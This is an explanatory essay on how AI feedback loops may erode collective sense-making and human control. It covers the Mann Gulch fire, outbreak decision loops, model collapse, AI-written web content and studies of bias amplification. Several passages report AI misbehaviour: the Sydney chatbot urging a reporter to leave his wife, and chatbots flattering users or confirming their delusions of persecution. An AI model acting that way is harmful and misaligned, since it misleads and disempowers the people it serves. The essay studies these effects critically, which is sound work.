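# How AI feedback loops could erode collective sense-making and displace humans from decisions

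## What sense-making and decision loops are

Sense-making is the process by which people, alone or together, turn scattered information into a shared account of what is happening that is good enough to act on. A decision loop is the repeated cycle of observing, interpreting, choosing, acting and learning from the result. Families, firms, courts and governments depend on both, and until recently people did nearly all of the work. AI systems now do some of it, such as summarising the news, sorting job applicants and scanning for disease outbreaks. Some researchers study what happens to a society as AI's share of this work grows.

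The worry is that AI could weaken both people's understanding of the world and their control over decisions. People increasingly learn about the world through AI systems, which learn in turn from what people and other AI systems write, so a mistake that enters this loop may come back looking like new confirmation. Meanwhile, the people and institutions that used to catch mistakes may lose practice, money or attention. Organisations also hand over decisions step by step, usually for sensible reasons, and people can end up keeping their titles and signing off on decisions without effective control, which means the ability to change an outcome in practice. Each problem would make the other worse, because people who can't tell what is going on are badly placed to object to it, and they have little reason to keep up if they play no part in decisions. This could happen over decades, without a sudden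 takeover or any single step that looks alarming.

The AI researchers Paul Christiano (2019) and Andrew Critch (2021) set out early versions of these ideas. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Adam Bales followed in 2024. Later versions appeared in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) and, most recently, in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026).

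### Sense-making

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick did much to establish the idea of sense-making, and one of his best-known cases is a forest fire. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) examines the deaths of 13 men at Mann Gulch, Montana, in August 1949. Most were smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute in. They expected what they called a 10:00 fire, one that a crew can surround by ten the next morning. They kept seeing signs that it was worse, but they could explain each one away. The foreman had stopped to eat and one man was taking photographs, which made the fire seem less serious. Then the foreman saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. He turned the men uphill, told them to drop their tools, lit a second fire in front of them and ordered them to lie down in its ashes. Doing so would have saved them, but nobody obeyed because the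 order seemed mad to them.

Weick argues that the problem here was hardly a bad decision, because people have nothing to decide until they have some idea of what is going on. Weick (2020) drew the same lesson in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* from Scott Snook's study of two F-15 pilots who shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook came to think that the pilots' misidentification of the helicopters needed explaining more than their choice to fire.

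Scholars do not agree on a definition of sense-making. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking in Organization Studies*, Brown, Colville and Pye (2015) found a rough consensus that it is how people seek a plausible understanding of confusing events, but much dispute over whether it happens in heads or in conversation, and whether it goes on all the time or only when something goes wrong. Guan and Rieh (2026) compare versions from other fields in *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*. The information scientist Brenda Dervin describes sense-making as bridging a gap in what one understands. The psychologist Gary Klein says people use a "frame", such as a story or a map, to decide which data count, and the data in turn reshape the frame. In all these versions, people build a workable understanding in order to act.

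Whole societies do this too, mostly by talking. In 2020 voters in Maricopa County, Arizona, noticed that Sharpie pens bled through their ballots, and many people online concluded that somebody was trying to void conservative votes. In *Misleading Ourselves*, Prochaska, Vera and colleagues (2024) coded about 1,000 tweets on ten election rumours from 2020 and 2022. They treat rumours, true or false, as a normal by-product of people trying to work things out. They found that when counting machines in the same county broke down in 2022, people interpreted the breakdown in light of the 2020 fraud story.

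The Maricopa case shows how sense-making differs from information. The ink had bled through, but people misunderstood what that meant. Sharpies were the right pens for those ballots, and the bleed-through did not invalidate a vote. Sense-making also differs from knowledge, which has to be true, or at least to have survived some testing, whereas sense-making has to be plausible and often quick. Firefighters now learn the escape fire as a tactic, but in 1949 one man had the idea and could not explain it in the time he had.

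Agreement is the easiest of the three to confuse with sense-making. Brown and colleagues note research in which members of a group held discrepant accounts about as often as shared ones, and groups like that still get things done. A group can also agree while misreading its situation, as the crew at Mann Gulch did when they largely agreed that the fire was small. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (2026) warns that software that interprets group discussions can make an agreement look cleaner than it was, so that the group acts on a decision without the support it seems to have. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, suspect that an AI system's early insight may also fix a group's attention before anyone has checked it. They base this on studies of human groups, not on an experiment of their own.

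### The decision loop in an outbreak

Engineers, managers and soldiers have all drawn similar loops. Chin and colleagues trace them from Walter Shewhart's statistical quality control in 1931, through Ross Ashby's cybernetics, to the military strategist John Boyd's "observe, orient, decide, act" loop. Their own version has three functions: sensing, decision-making and intervention. The five-stage version here makes interpreting a separate stage, because the crew at Mann Gulch failed at it, and adds learning, the stage where correction happens.

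Suppose a district hospital admits six people in one week with high fever and bleeding. Somebody has to notice that this is odd. A nurse remarks that three of the patients work at the same abattoir, and an officer at the country's health ministry finds a news story about deaths in a second town. Software already does much of the sifting at this stage. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system that processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day. According to WHO's *EIOS collaboration* page, WHO and its partners have been developing tools to summarise clusters of articles, flag anomalies and make irrelevant items less prominent. People then read what is left. According to the EIOS newsletter, South Korea's disease-control agency used the system to screen nearly 100,000 articles between June and October 2023 and detected 425 events,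 or about one for every 235 articles.

Next the ministry has to work out what is happening, including whether the cases are one outbreak or two unrelated clusters. WHO's *National health emergency alert and response framework* (2025) gives officials a quick risk assessment that takes under an hour and a fuller one that takes under 48. The fuller one produces a risk level, a set of countermeasures and a list of unknowns. For a few diseases, including smallpox, a country must notify WHO of even a single case. For an unfamiliar event, officials ask whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, and whether it poses a significant risk of international spread or of travel and trade restrictions. If the answers point to a possible international emergency, they have 24 hours from the assessment to notify WHO.

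These are judgments, since only someone who knows what an ordinary August looks like in that district can tell what is unusual. An official might now save hours by asking an AI system to summarize the case reports. Guan and Rieh point out that readers of such summaries are left to judge whether the result sounds plausible, and may not see how the system weighed conflicting evidence or what it left out.

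Someone then decides whether to close the abattoir, isolate the ward or wait for the laboratory's results. WHO leaves each country to settle who is responsible, so this may be the minister, a public health agency or an incident manager. Facts alone do not settle the choice, because closing the abattoir costs people their wages and a false alarm makes the next warning harder to believe. Response teams, mobile laboratories and community health workers then carry out the decision. Their actions change what the ministry observes next, as when more testing finds more cases.

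Finally, the ministry learns from new case counts whether its decisions worked, and reviewers compare events with the written reasons for each decision. Resolve to Save Lives' *The World Health Organization further endorses 7-1-7* reports that WHO has built a timetable called 7-1-7 into its framework. The timetable gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the first response.

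Outsiders also correct the ministry. Villagers who turn a burial team away are giving the ministry information it can use. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), writing about automated public administration, argues that civic protest corrects agencies in a way no internal feedback mechanism can, and that agencies tend to treat it as a challenge to their authority. So people still observe, interpret, choose and correct in this loop, though software is used most for observing and is starting to be used for interpreting.

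### Reinforcing loops, balancing loops and loop gain

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which an effect influences its own cause. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop counteracts it. In an outbreak, infected people infect others, who go on to infect more, which is a reinforcing loop. Rising case counts also lead to more testing and isolation, which slow the spread and form a balancing loop. Beliefs about the outbreak can form loops too. If a rumour spreads that patients never leave the isolation ward alive, families keep their sick at home longer, so patients arrive later and die more often, which makes the rumour more believable.

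Even careful institutions can make self-fulfilling predictions. Weick gives an example from intensive care, where doctors may predict that an infant born at 22 or 23 weeks will die and withdraw life support because of that prediction. The infant's death then appears to confirm it. The doctors may well be right, but they can't tell from the outcome whether the infant would have survived with life support.

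How much a loop matters depends on its gain, written *g*: the fraction of a disturbance that returns after one trip round. Start with a disturbance of 1. The first trip brings back *g*, the next brings back *g* times *g*, and so on, which gives a total of

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

The total is 2 at *g* = 0.5 and 10 at *g* = 0.9. At *g* = 1, each trip brings back as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. The total rises much faster as *g* approaches 1. Increasing *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total only from 2 to 2.5, while increasing it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20.

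Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic. The gain of the infection loop is the average number of people each case infects. If that number stays at 0.9, one imported case leads on average to ten cases in total, including itself. If it is above 1, "without limit" describes only the start of the outbreak, because a real outbreak eventually runs short of people to infect. There is no standard way to measure *g* for beliefs, so the numbers that follow are only illustrations.

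Balancing loops subtract from the gain. If each false report leads, through repetition, to another 1.1 false reports, and editors, rivals and sceptical neighbours stop 0.6 of those, the net gain is 0.5 and one false report becomes 2 in total. If checking weakens and stops only 0.2, the net gain is 0.9 and one false report becomes 10, even though people repeat things as much as before. If checking stops only 0.1, the net gain is 1 and the total grows without limit. This assumes that corrections arrive as fast as repetitions do. Slower corrections have more to undo, which is one reason to count days, as the 7-1-7 target does.

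### What destabilisation means

Destabilisation here means that correcting loops weaken relative to reinforcing ones, not merely that people hold more false beliefs. If ten false reports start in a town in a month and the gain is 0.5, the total reaches 20. If only three start in a second town but the gain is 0.9, the total there is higher, at 30. In a month when no false reports start, asking people what they believe would not reveal any difference between the towns.

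Mann Gulch fits this definition well. The false belief was there from the beginning, since the spotters on the aircraft also thought the fire was a 10:00 fire. During the afternoon, the crew lost the ability to correct it. Their radio had smashed on landing, and the men became strung out along the slope in smoke and deafening noise. The second in command, who was supposed to bring up the rear and repeat orders so that everyone had them right, had gone to the front. In Weick's account, the sense of what is happening and the means to rebuild it "collapse together". By the time the foreman lit his escape fire, the men had no way to test whether he was mad.

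A definition this broad might condemn every technology that changes how people think, so it is worth trying on three old ones.

The printing press strengthened both kinds of loop, at different speeds. Printers could reproduce errors and libels as easily as scripture, and a handbook for witch-hunters went through many editions after the 1480s. But print also let readers in different cities compare the same page, and it made corrections cheap to publish. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, about two centuries after Gutenberg. Early print was plausibly destabilising for several generations, until institutions for checking claims caught up. This history gives some reassurance that societies can eventually adapt to such a change, but little that they will do so quickly.

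Many people who rely on calculators can no longer do long division, but this loss of skill does not create a feedback loop, because a wrong answer does not feed back into the calculator and make its next answer worse. Kulveit and colleagues add that calculators took over the arithmetic but still required someone who understood when to use them, while AI systems increasingly handle both.

Satellite navigation is harder to judge. Drivers who follow the screen get less practice at finding their way, so they rely on the screen more, which is a reinforcing loop. Their sense of direction, which used to catch bad routes, fades. But the damage stays small because a driver whose map shows a bridge can look through the windscreen and see a river. This is the most important correcting loop, and it doesn't depend on the device. People can't directly observe much of what a society needs to know about,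 such as the state of its economy or an epidemic three provinces away. They learn of it through reports, so it matters a great deal who or what writes them.

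## When machine output returns as evidence

Suppose a chatbot gives someone the wrong year for the opening of a small-town bridge, and that person puts the year on a local history page. An AI search engine cites the page, a travel site copies the search engine's answer, and a new model later trains on all of it. Anyone who checks the date then finds several sources that agree, even though they all trace back to the chatbot's mistake and no one has checked the plaque on the bridge.

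AI output can return as evidence faster through search than through training, since a new model takes months to build. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, then ran the cited pages through Pangram, a detector that estimates from patterns of wording whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged about 16% of the 19,154 pages whose text they could retrieve, and the share ranged from 7% of ChatGPT's sources to 28% of Copilot's. The true share is probably higher, because Pangram missed 31% of a test set of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate, and many may be.

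A reader who judges a claim by how many pages repeat it can be misled even when the pages are accurate. Agreement between sources is evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of *r*, *n* sources provide as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At *r* = 0.5, ten pages provide as much evidence as about 1.8 independent ones.

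### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues studied the training part of this loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later model on text generated by the one before it. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church-building with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, quality fell only slightly. Researchers now use "model collapse" for this loss of rare cases and variety in models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output.

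Repeatedly fitting a bell curve shows the mechanism without a neural network. The first curve has a variance of 1. Each later curve is fitted to 100 samples from the one before by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those samples most probable. Each fit measures spread around the samples' own average, which is slightly closer to them than the true centre is, so the new variance is on average 99/100 of the previous one. After 50 generations the expected variance is 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61.

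Rare cases are affected most. When the variance has fallen to 0.61, values at least three of the original standard deviations from the centre fall in frequency from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 8,700, assuming the centre stays fixed. But the centre drifts too, and its expected squared error equals the variance lost. Eventually the distribution narrows to a spike away from the original centre.

Each generation adds a new loss of 0.01 and passes on 0.99 of the loss so far, so the loop gain is 0.99. The total loss is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which is the entire variance. A small supply of real data is enough to prevent most of this loss. If 10% of each sample comes from the true curve, each generation passes on only 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 of the earlier loss. The total is then 0.01/(1 − 0.891), or about 0.09, and the variance settles near 0.91. This calculation ignores the drift of the centre, which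 puts a little spread back. With drift included, the variance settles near 0.95.

The simple version also discards all earlier data in every round, which AI developers have no reason to do. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analysed a loop that keeps all earlier data and adds a new batch each round, without labelling which samples are real. If the loop starts with *n* real samples, the expected variance never falls below the true variance by more than a fraction 2/*n*, which is 2% for 100 samples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had found something similar for linear regression in 2024. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), they showed that error stays bounded when data accumulate but grows steadily when each generation's data replace the last.

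An error can stay bounded without ever disappearing. For the fit to converge on the truth, fresh real data must keep arriving, though Turgeman and Tirer show that any fixed share of each batch is enough, however small. If the batches are of equal size, the share can even shrink towards zero, provided it does so slowly enough. Shrinking as one over the logarithm of the number of rounds is slow enough, but one over the square root is too fast. While AI generates less than half of each batch, the estimate of the centre improves about as fast as it would on real data alone. Above half, improvement slows, and it almost stops as the generated share nears 100%.

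Other papers are more pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can induce collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. Some of this disagreement is over what "collapse" means. A model that stays 2% too narrow forever has collapsed if the word means failing to converge on the truth, but not if it means that errors grow without limit.

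Developers can also filter repetitive or machine-made pages out of their training data, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* reports that selecting data by entropy, a measure of variety, improved image generators caught in such a loop. Models have kept improving rapidly while the web has filled with their output, so the forecast that model collapse would make AI systems in general worse has so far been wrong. Model collapse remains a reasonable worry for facts that only a few pages record, like the date of the bridge, because a model can lose those while its average performance improves.

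Training can spread new patterns as well as lose old ones. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, internally code-named Sydney, sent a *New York Times* reporter messages declaring its love and urging him to leave his wife. Transcripts and commentary spread across the web. Microsoft quickly restricted the chatbot, but later models trained on that text, including other companies', could play Sydney when a user asked. Kulveit and colleagues treat the case, which is only an anecdote, as an early example of a pattern passing between AI systems through the public record. Models can imitate Hamlet for the same reason, but Sydney came from a chatbot's output rather than a human author.

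### An AI that learns from people who learn from it

The collapse models leave out people, who also read the output and change their minds. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes them. Each person in its model starts with one clue about an unknown quantity and never gets another. All the clues are equally reliable. In each round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of their neighbours' beliefs, until everyone agrees. The best possible answer is the plain average of all the original clues, and the "learning gap" is the distance between that answer and the one people settle on. The gap is usually above zero because some people's clues get repeated more than others'.

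An AI aggregator then joins in. In each round *t* it takes a weighted average of people's current beliefs, *m*, and blends it with its own previous output, *a*:

*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρ a*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*) *m*(*t*)

The weights in *m* are the training weights, which set how much each group counts. A higher *ρ* means slower updating. People in turn give some weight to the AI's output and the rest to their neighbours.

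Take two towns that share a valley, one with 200 residents and one with 100. Everybody has a guess at what share of the valley's wells is contaminated. The guesses average 10% in the large town and 40% in the small one, so the best answer is 20%. Two people from the same town are four times as likely to be in touch as two people from different towns. Without any AI, the valley settles on 17.5%, because people in the large town mostly hear one another and their guesses end up with three-quarters of the influence instead of two-thirds. The paper's formula gives these results once an AI joins:

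| Training weights and reliance on the AI | Fast AI (*ρ* = 0.1) | Slow AI (*ρ* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights match population; everybody gives the AI half their weight | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Weights match population; large town gives it 5%, small town 95% | 16.7% | 18.6% |
| 90% of the weight on the large town; everybody gives the AI half | 14.8% | 13.5% |

In the first row, the AI helps at either speed. In the second, different people rely on the same AI, and the fast version does worse than no AI. A slow AI largely keeps its first summary, which it made from the original guesses before people had influenced one another. A fast AI keeps going back to people who have already absorbed the large town's view and the AI's own earlier answers.

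Whoever builds such a system can't know exactly how segregated its users are or who will rely on it most, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that shrink the learning gap across a range of these conditions. They prove that practically no weights work across the whole range if the AI updates faster than a threshold speed, but some do if it updates more slowly. The proof covers ranges that include severe segregation, beyond 40 to 1 for towns of these sizes. Slow updating doesn't make up for bad weights. In the last row of the table, the slow AI does the most damage because it preserves a lopsided first summary. With towns of these sizes, any weight above 80% on the large town makes the AI harmful, and more segregation makes it worse. Favoring the small town doesn't reliably fix this, since it can overcorrect when the towns mix freely and also fail when they barely mix.

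They also compare one global AI with several local ones. Suppose the large town has first-hand knowledge of the hospital and the small town has first-hand knowledge of the mine. A local AI for each subject, trained on the town that knows about it, narrows the gap on both. A single global AI uses the same training weights for both subjects, so giving the large town more weight to improve accuracy on the hospital leaves less for the small town, which knows about the mine. The global AI must therefore do worse than the local pair on at least one subject.

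That proof depends heavily on the shared weights. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that consults the hospital's website for one question and the mine's inspection reports for the other, even if one company serves the whole world. The result is a better argument against averaging everything together than against large AI systems as such. The other strong assumption is that nobody ever gets a second clue, so no resident of the valley can test a well.

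### How much of the record AI has written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many language models train on. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%) contained text that AI had written or edited. Among English-only pages, the estimate was 33%.

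The main detector, an open version of Pangram, was tested for false positives on pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages. It detected about 72% of known AI text in English but only 36% in other languages. The estimate is corrected for both kinds of error, but it rests mostly on this detector because the second one performed close to chance on real web pages. The estimate also leaves out short posts and anything behind a login, which excludes much of social media.

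Using the same archive and open detector, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a far lower share in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, with signs of AI in 10% of English pages in July 2026. They did not correct for AI text that the detector missed. If it caught 72%, as in the English tests above, that correction would raise the share only to about 14%, and removing false alarms would lower it again. Pew Research Center, which published the survey, also fed the detector all the body text on a page, whereas Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages with little of it. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, so the share for English pages could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

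Estimates for new pages agree better. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled the Internet Archive and also estimated about 35%, for websites new in mid-2025. Graphite, a marketing agency, looked only at articles and lists in English. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), it classed about half of new ones as mainly AI-generated, a share that has been flat since early 2025.

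AI text is least common where people are most likely to look for an authoritative source. Visokay and colleagues estimate it at 12% of pages on the most heavily linked sites, 28% on the least linked, and about 6% on US government and university domains. The best figure for news is over a year old. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) detected AI in roughly 9% of 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers in the summer of 2025, mostly in small local outlets. A second detector checked 1,000 of the articles and disagreed with the first, Pangram, on 118. Nearly all of these were articles that Pangram had flagged as AI and the second detector had classified as human.

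The highest estimates are for research papers. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that AI helped to write or edit 89% of open-access biomedical papers in December 2025, with a standard error of 3 points. They tracked 379 words that language models favour. One of them, "these", appeared in 50% of abstracts that month, compared with the 33% predicted by the trend from 2018 to 2022. If AI help accounts for the excess, it must have reached at least (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 25%, of abstracts. Combining many such words raises this minimum, and they take the highest reliable value as their estimate. The method assumes that scientists' own vocabulary would have stayed on trend, so the estimate is too high if people have picked up the tracked words from reading AI text. Surveys of scientists broadly support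 the estimate, however. In one from mid-2025, over 70% said they used AI for writing.

AI can help with the wording of a paper without affecting its findings. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that the shift in word use affects slightly over a thousand words and leaves most scientific vocabulary unchanged. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of passages from discussion sections but only 32% of passages of the same length from methods sections. Mathematics may be different because the text of a proof is the finding. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector built for mathematical writing, flagged between 15% and 42% of proof passages in May 2026, depending on the field.

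The detectors behind these figures estimate whether a person or a model chose the words, but the feedback loop depends on where the information came from. A paper that AI polished throughout can still report the blood pressure of 400 real patients, which is the kind of fresh data that Turgeman and Tirer require. If a person rewords a chatbot's answer, the resulting page adds no new information, and no detector will flag it. None of these surveys measures the share of new information, which would show how close the real loop is to the dangerous range.

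Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were about a third more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. They found no statistically significant increase in the rate of factual errors in months with more AI text, though 33 monthly samples could easily miss a modest rise. The early stages of collapse would reduce variety without adding errors, but we would expect the same when millions of people start using the same few writing tools, even without a feedback loop.

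### Where something besides text corrects the output

Some errors in machine output come to light even if nobody suspects them. A programmer who copies a faulty function from a chatbot finds out when the program crashes. A wrong forecast for Tuesday is exposed by what happens that day, and proof-checking software rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. Each failure acts like a real sample in the bell-curve model. Developers can also train on such results directly. Dolezal and colleagues expect the later stages of training, which mostly use newly made data or feedback from an environment, to escape the effects of AI text on the web.

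Outcomes correct errors less effectively in medicine and economics. Patients who follow bad advice may get worse, but only months later, and their decline could have many other causes. The health ministry's outbreak team will learn from new case counts whether it misread the situation, but by then the error may have spread for a week.

For some questions, readers will normally find only other text, such as what a minor official did in 1974, whether a builder is reliable, or what a court meant by an ambiguous phrase. Some of these have evidence behind them, in an archive or in somebody's memory, just as the bridge has its plaque. But people who rely on the wrong year for the bridge will never be harmed by it, so the error gives them no reason to check. It will be corrected only if somebody makes the trip anyway and publishes what they find. Search engines and future models will then weigh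 that one page against all the pages that agree with each other.

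## How AI systems and their users shape each other's beliefs

Many people talk to chatbots, even about their health and their marriages, and developers train later systems partly on how users respond. Discussions of how this affects beliefs often confuse three effects. In amplification, a small bias grows as a person and a system respond to each other. In convergence, many people drift towards the same answers. In persuasion, a system shifts people's beliefs in a chosen direction.

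Suppose five residents of a valley guess that 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of its wells are contaminated, and the true figure is 32%. Their average guess, 30%, is slightly too low. If it falls to 28% after they consult a chatbot for a week and to 24% after a month, the chatbot is amplifying their small error. If the guesses instead become 26%, 28%, 30%, 32% and 34%, they have converged, but their average is still 30%. If a mining company runs a chatbot that argues the wells are safe, and every original guess falls by ten points, the chatbot has persuaded the residents, but they disagree with each other as much as before.

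Each effect therefore needs its own evidence. To show amplification, researchers have to measure people's own judgments repeatedly and find that errors grow faster than they would without the AI. To show convergence, they have to find that people's answers become less spread out than those of a control group. Persuasion requires a shift in the average answer toward a target fixed in advance, again compared with a control group. To show a feedback loop, researchers also need evidence that the system changes in response to its users.

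### Amplification

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) created most of such a loop with a simple task. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on those 5,000 answers classified groups as "sad" 65% of the time. Another 50 people, who had shown no overall bias in practice rounds, then did 300 trials in which they saw the network's answer after giving their own. The share of "sad" among their initial answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

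The last group's bias averaged about 6 points, compared with 3 in the first group, so one pass through the loop doubled it. Nobody retrained the network on the last group's answers or checked whether the bias lasted.

When people replaced the network in the chain, the bias did not grow. This was partly because people's answers were less slanted than the network's, and partly because participants were more likely to change their answer when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI but only 11% of disagreements with another person. When the researchers presented a person's answers as an AI's, participants changed theirs in 32% of disagreements.

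The network exaggerated the bias because the labels it learned from were unreliable. If labels are random except for a slight tilt towards "sad", a network will be right most often by always guessing "sad", and a network trained on such labels did so. When the researchers trained another network on correct labels but switched 3% of them to "sad", its bias stayed at exactly 3%. This amplification should therefore be worst where people judge poorly and developers have no better training data.

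The other experiments tested only the system's effect on people. In one, an algorithm gave estimates of the share of dots moving right that were 25 points too high. This shifted people's estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, though the two effects were about equally large. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%.

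A chatbot's tendency to flatter its users, which researchers call sycophancy, could amplify a bias within one conversation. For example, a man might say his sister is selfish, then make a stronger accusation after the chatbot agrees. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that Cheng and colleagues (2026) found flattering answers common across leading models. These answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, and more inclined to trust and depend on the AI.

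A chatbot seems less able to raise people's confidence in their political opinions than in their side of a personal dispute. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told a chatbot either to strengthen or to weaken people's existing views. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could raise it. One possible reason is that people have already heard most of the arguments for their own side on immigration, whereas nobody else has judged their dispute with a sister.

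### Flattery and deference in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In the paper, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions. The definition concerns how people handle their situation, not how much money or freedom they have, so even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense.

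A transcript rarely reveals what somebody's values are, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment instead. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose test on a scale of four levels. Anthropic published these rates:

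| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For beliefs, "mild" includes an AI leaving a minor factual error uncorrected, and "severe" means it confirms a delusion or invents information. For actions, asking the AI whether to send a message now is mild, and handing over decisions across much of one's life is severe.

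Potential varied widely with the subject of the conversation. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle according to the paper, or 9.5% according to Anthropic's chart. The figure was roughly 5% both for health and for society and culture, but under 1% for software development, which featured in 40% of all conversations.

False beliefs came more often from Claude flattering users than from Claude making things up. In some severe cases, users said they were being watched or persecuted, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users built a larger story on each reply. Claude seems to have amplified these beliefs, although nobody measured what the users believed beforehand. About 1 in 2,100 conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had acted against their own values, for instance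 by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply from about June 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain this, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. But the people giving ratings may have changed. As models improved, fewer users would have had an ordinary failure to complain about, so personal conversations would make up more of the sample.

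Users gave more approval than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. If developers trained models on that approval, the models would learn to produce more such conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this feedback loop, a preference model, which scores answers to guide training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without the model, so it didn't do much to strengthen the pattern or correct it. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

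The transcripts don't show what users did or believed after their conversations. The man with the selfish sister may have phoned her later and changed his mind, or he may not speak to her for years. He may also have been just as sure before he opened the chatbot, and the study had no comparison group of similar people who asked a friend instead. The rates therefore describe only the conversations, and could overstate or understate the lasting effect on beliefs.

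### When the advice is correct

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit to pay for repainting. The chatbot correctly says no and drafts a letter, which she sends without reading, and she gets her money back. By the definition above, she is not disempowered, since her belief is true and the letter did what she wanted. Sharma and colleagues explicitly distinguish deference from disempowerment, because people often defer for good reasons. But if she handled all her affairs this way, their rating scale would probably flag her conversations, because it measures how much people hand over, regardless of the outcome.

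*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses the word "epistemia" for a state in which people feel they know something without having done the work of judging it. By that account, even the single letter would be a problem. This seems too strict for one tenant, because most people know their rights second-hand, and a good adviser can teach as well as decide, as the accurate algorithm did with the moving dots.

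If the law changes and the chatbot keeps giving the old answer, the tenant will not notice, but someone else might. If 300 tenants ask the same question and each has a 1% chance of checking the answer and reporting the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Almost everyone can defer to the chatbot without much harm, as long as a few people check independently and someone acts on their reports. But if all 300 check with a second chatbot that learned from the same outdated pages, they may all miss the mistake.

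### Convergence and the lock-in hypothesis

People who consult the same source also tend to produce similar things. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) summarises controlled studies by Doshi and Hauser, Padmakumar and He, and Anderson and colleagues, all from 2024. These found that AI help can make one person's writing or ideas better or more novel while reducing variety across people. Writers have little reason to notice the lost variety, because they can see that their own stories have improved but not that those stories now resemble many others.

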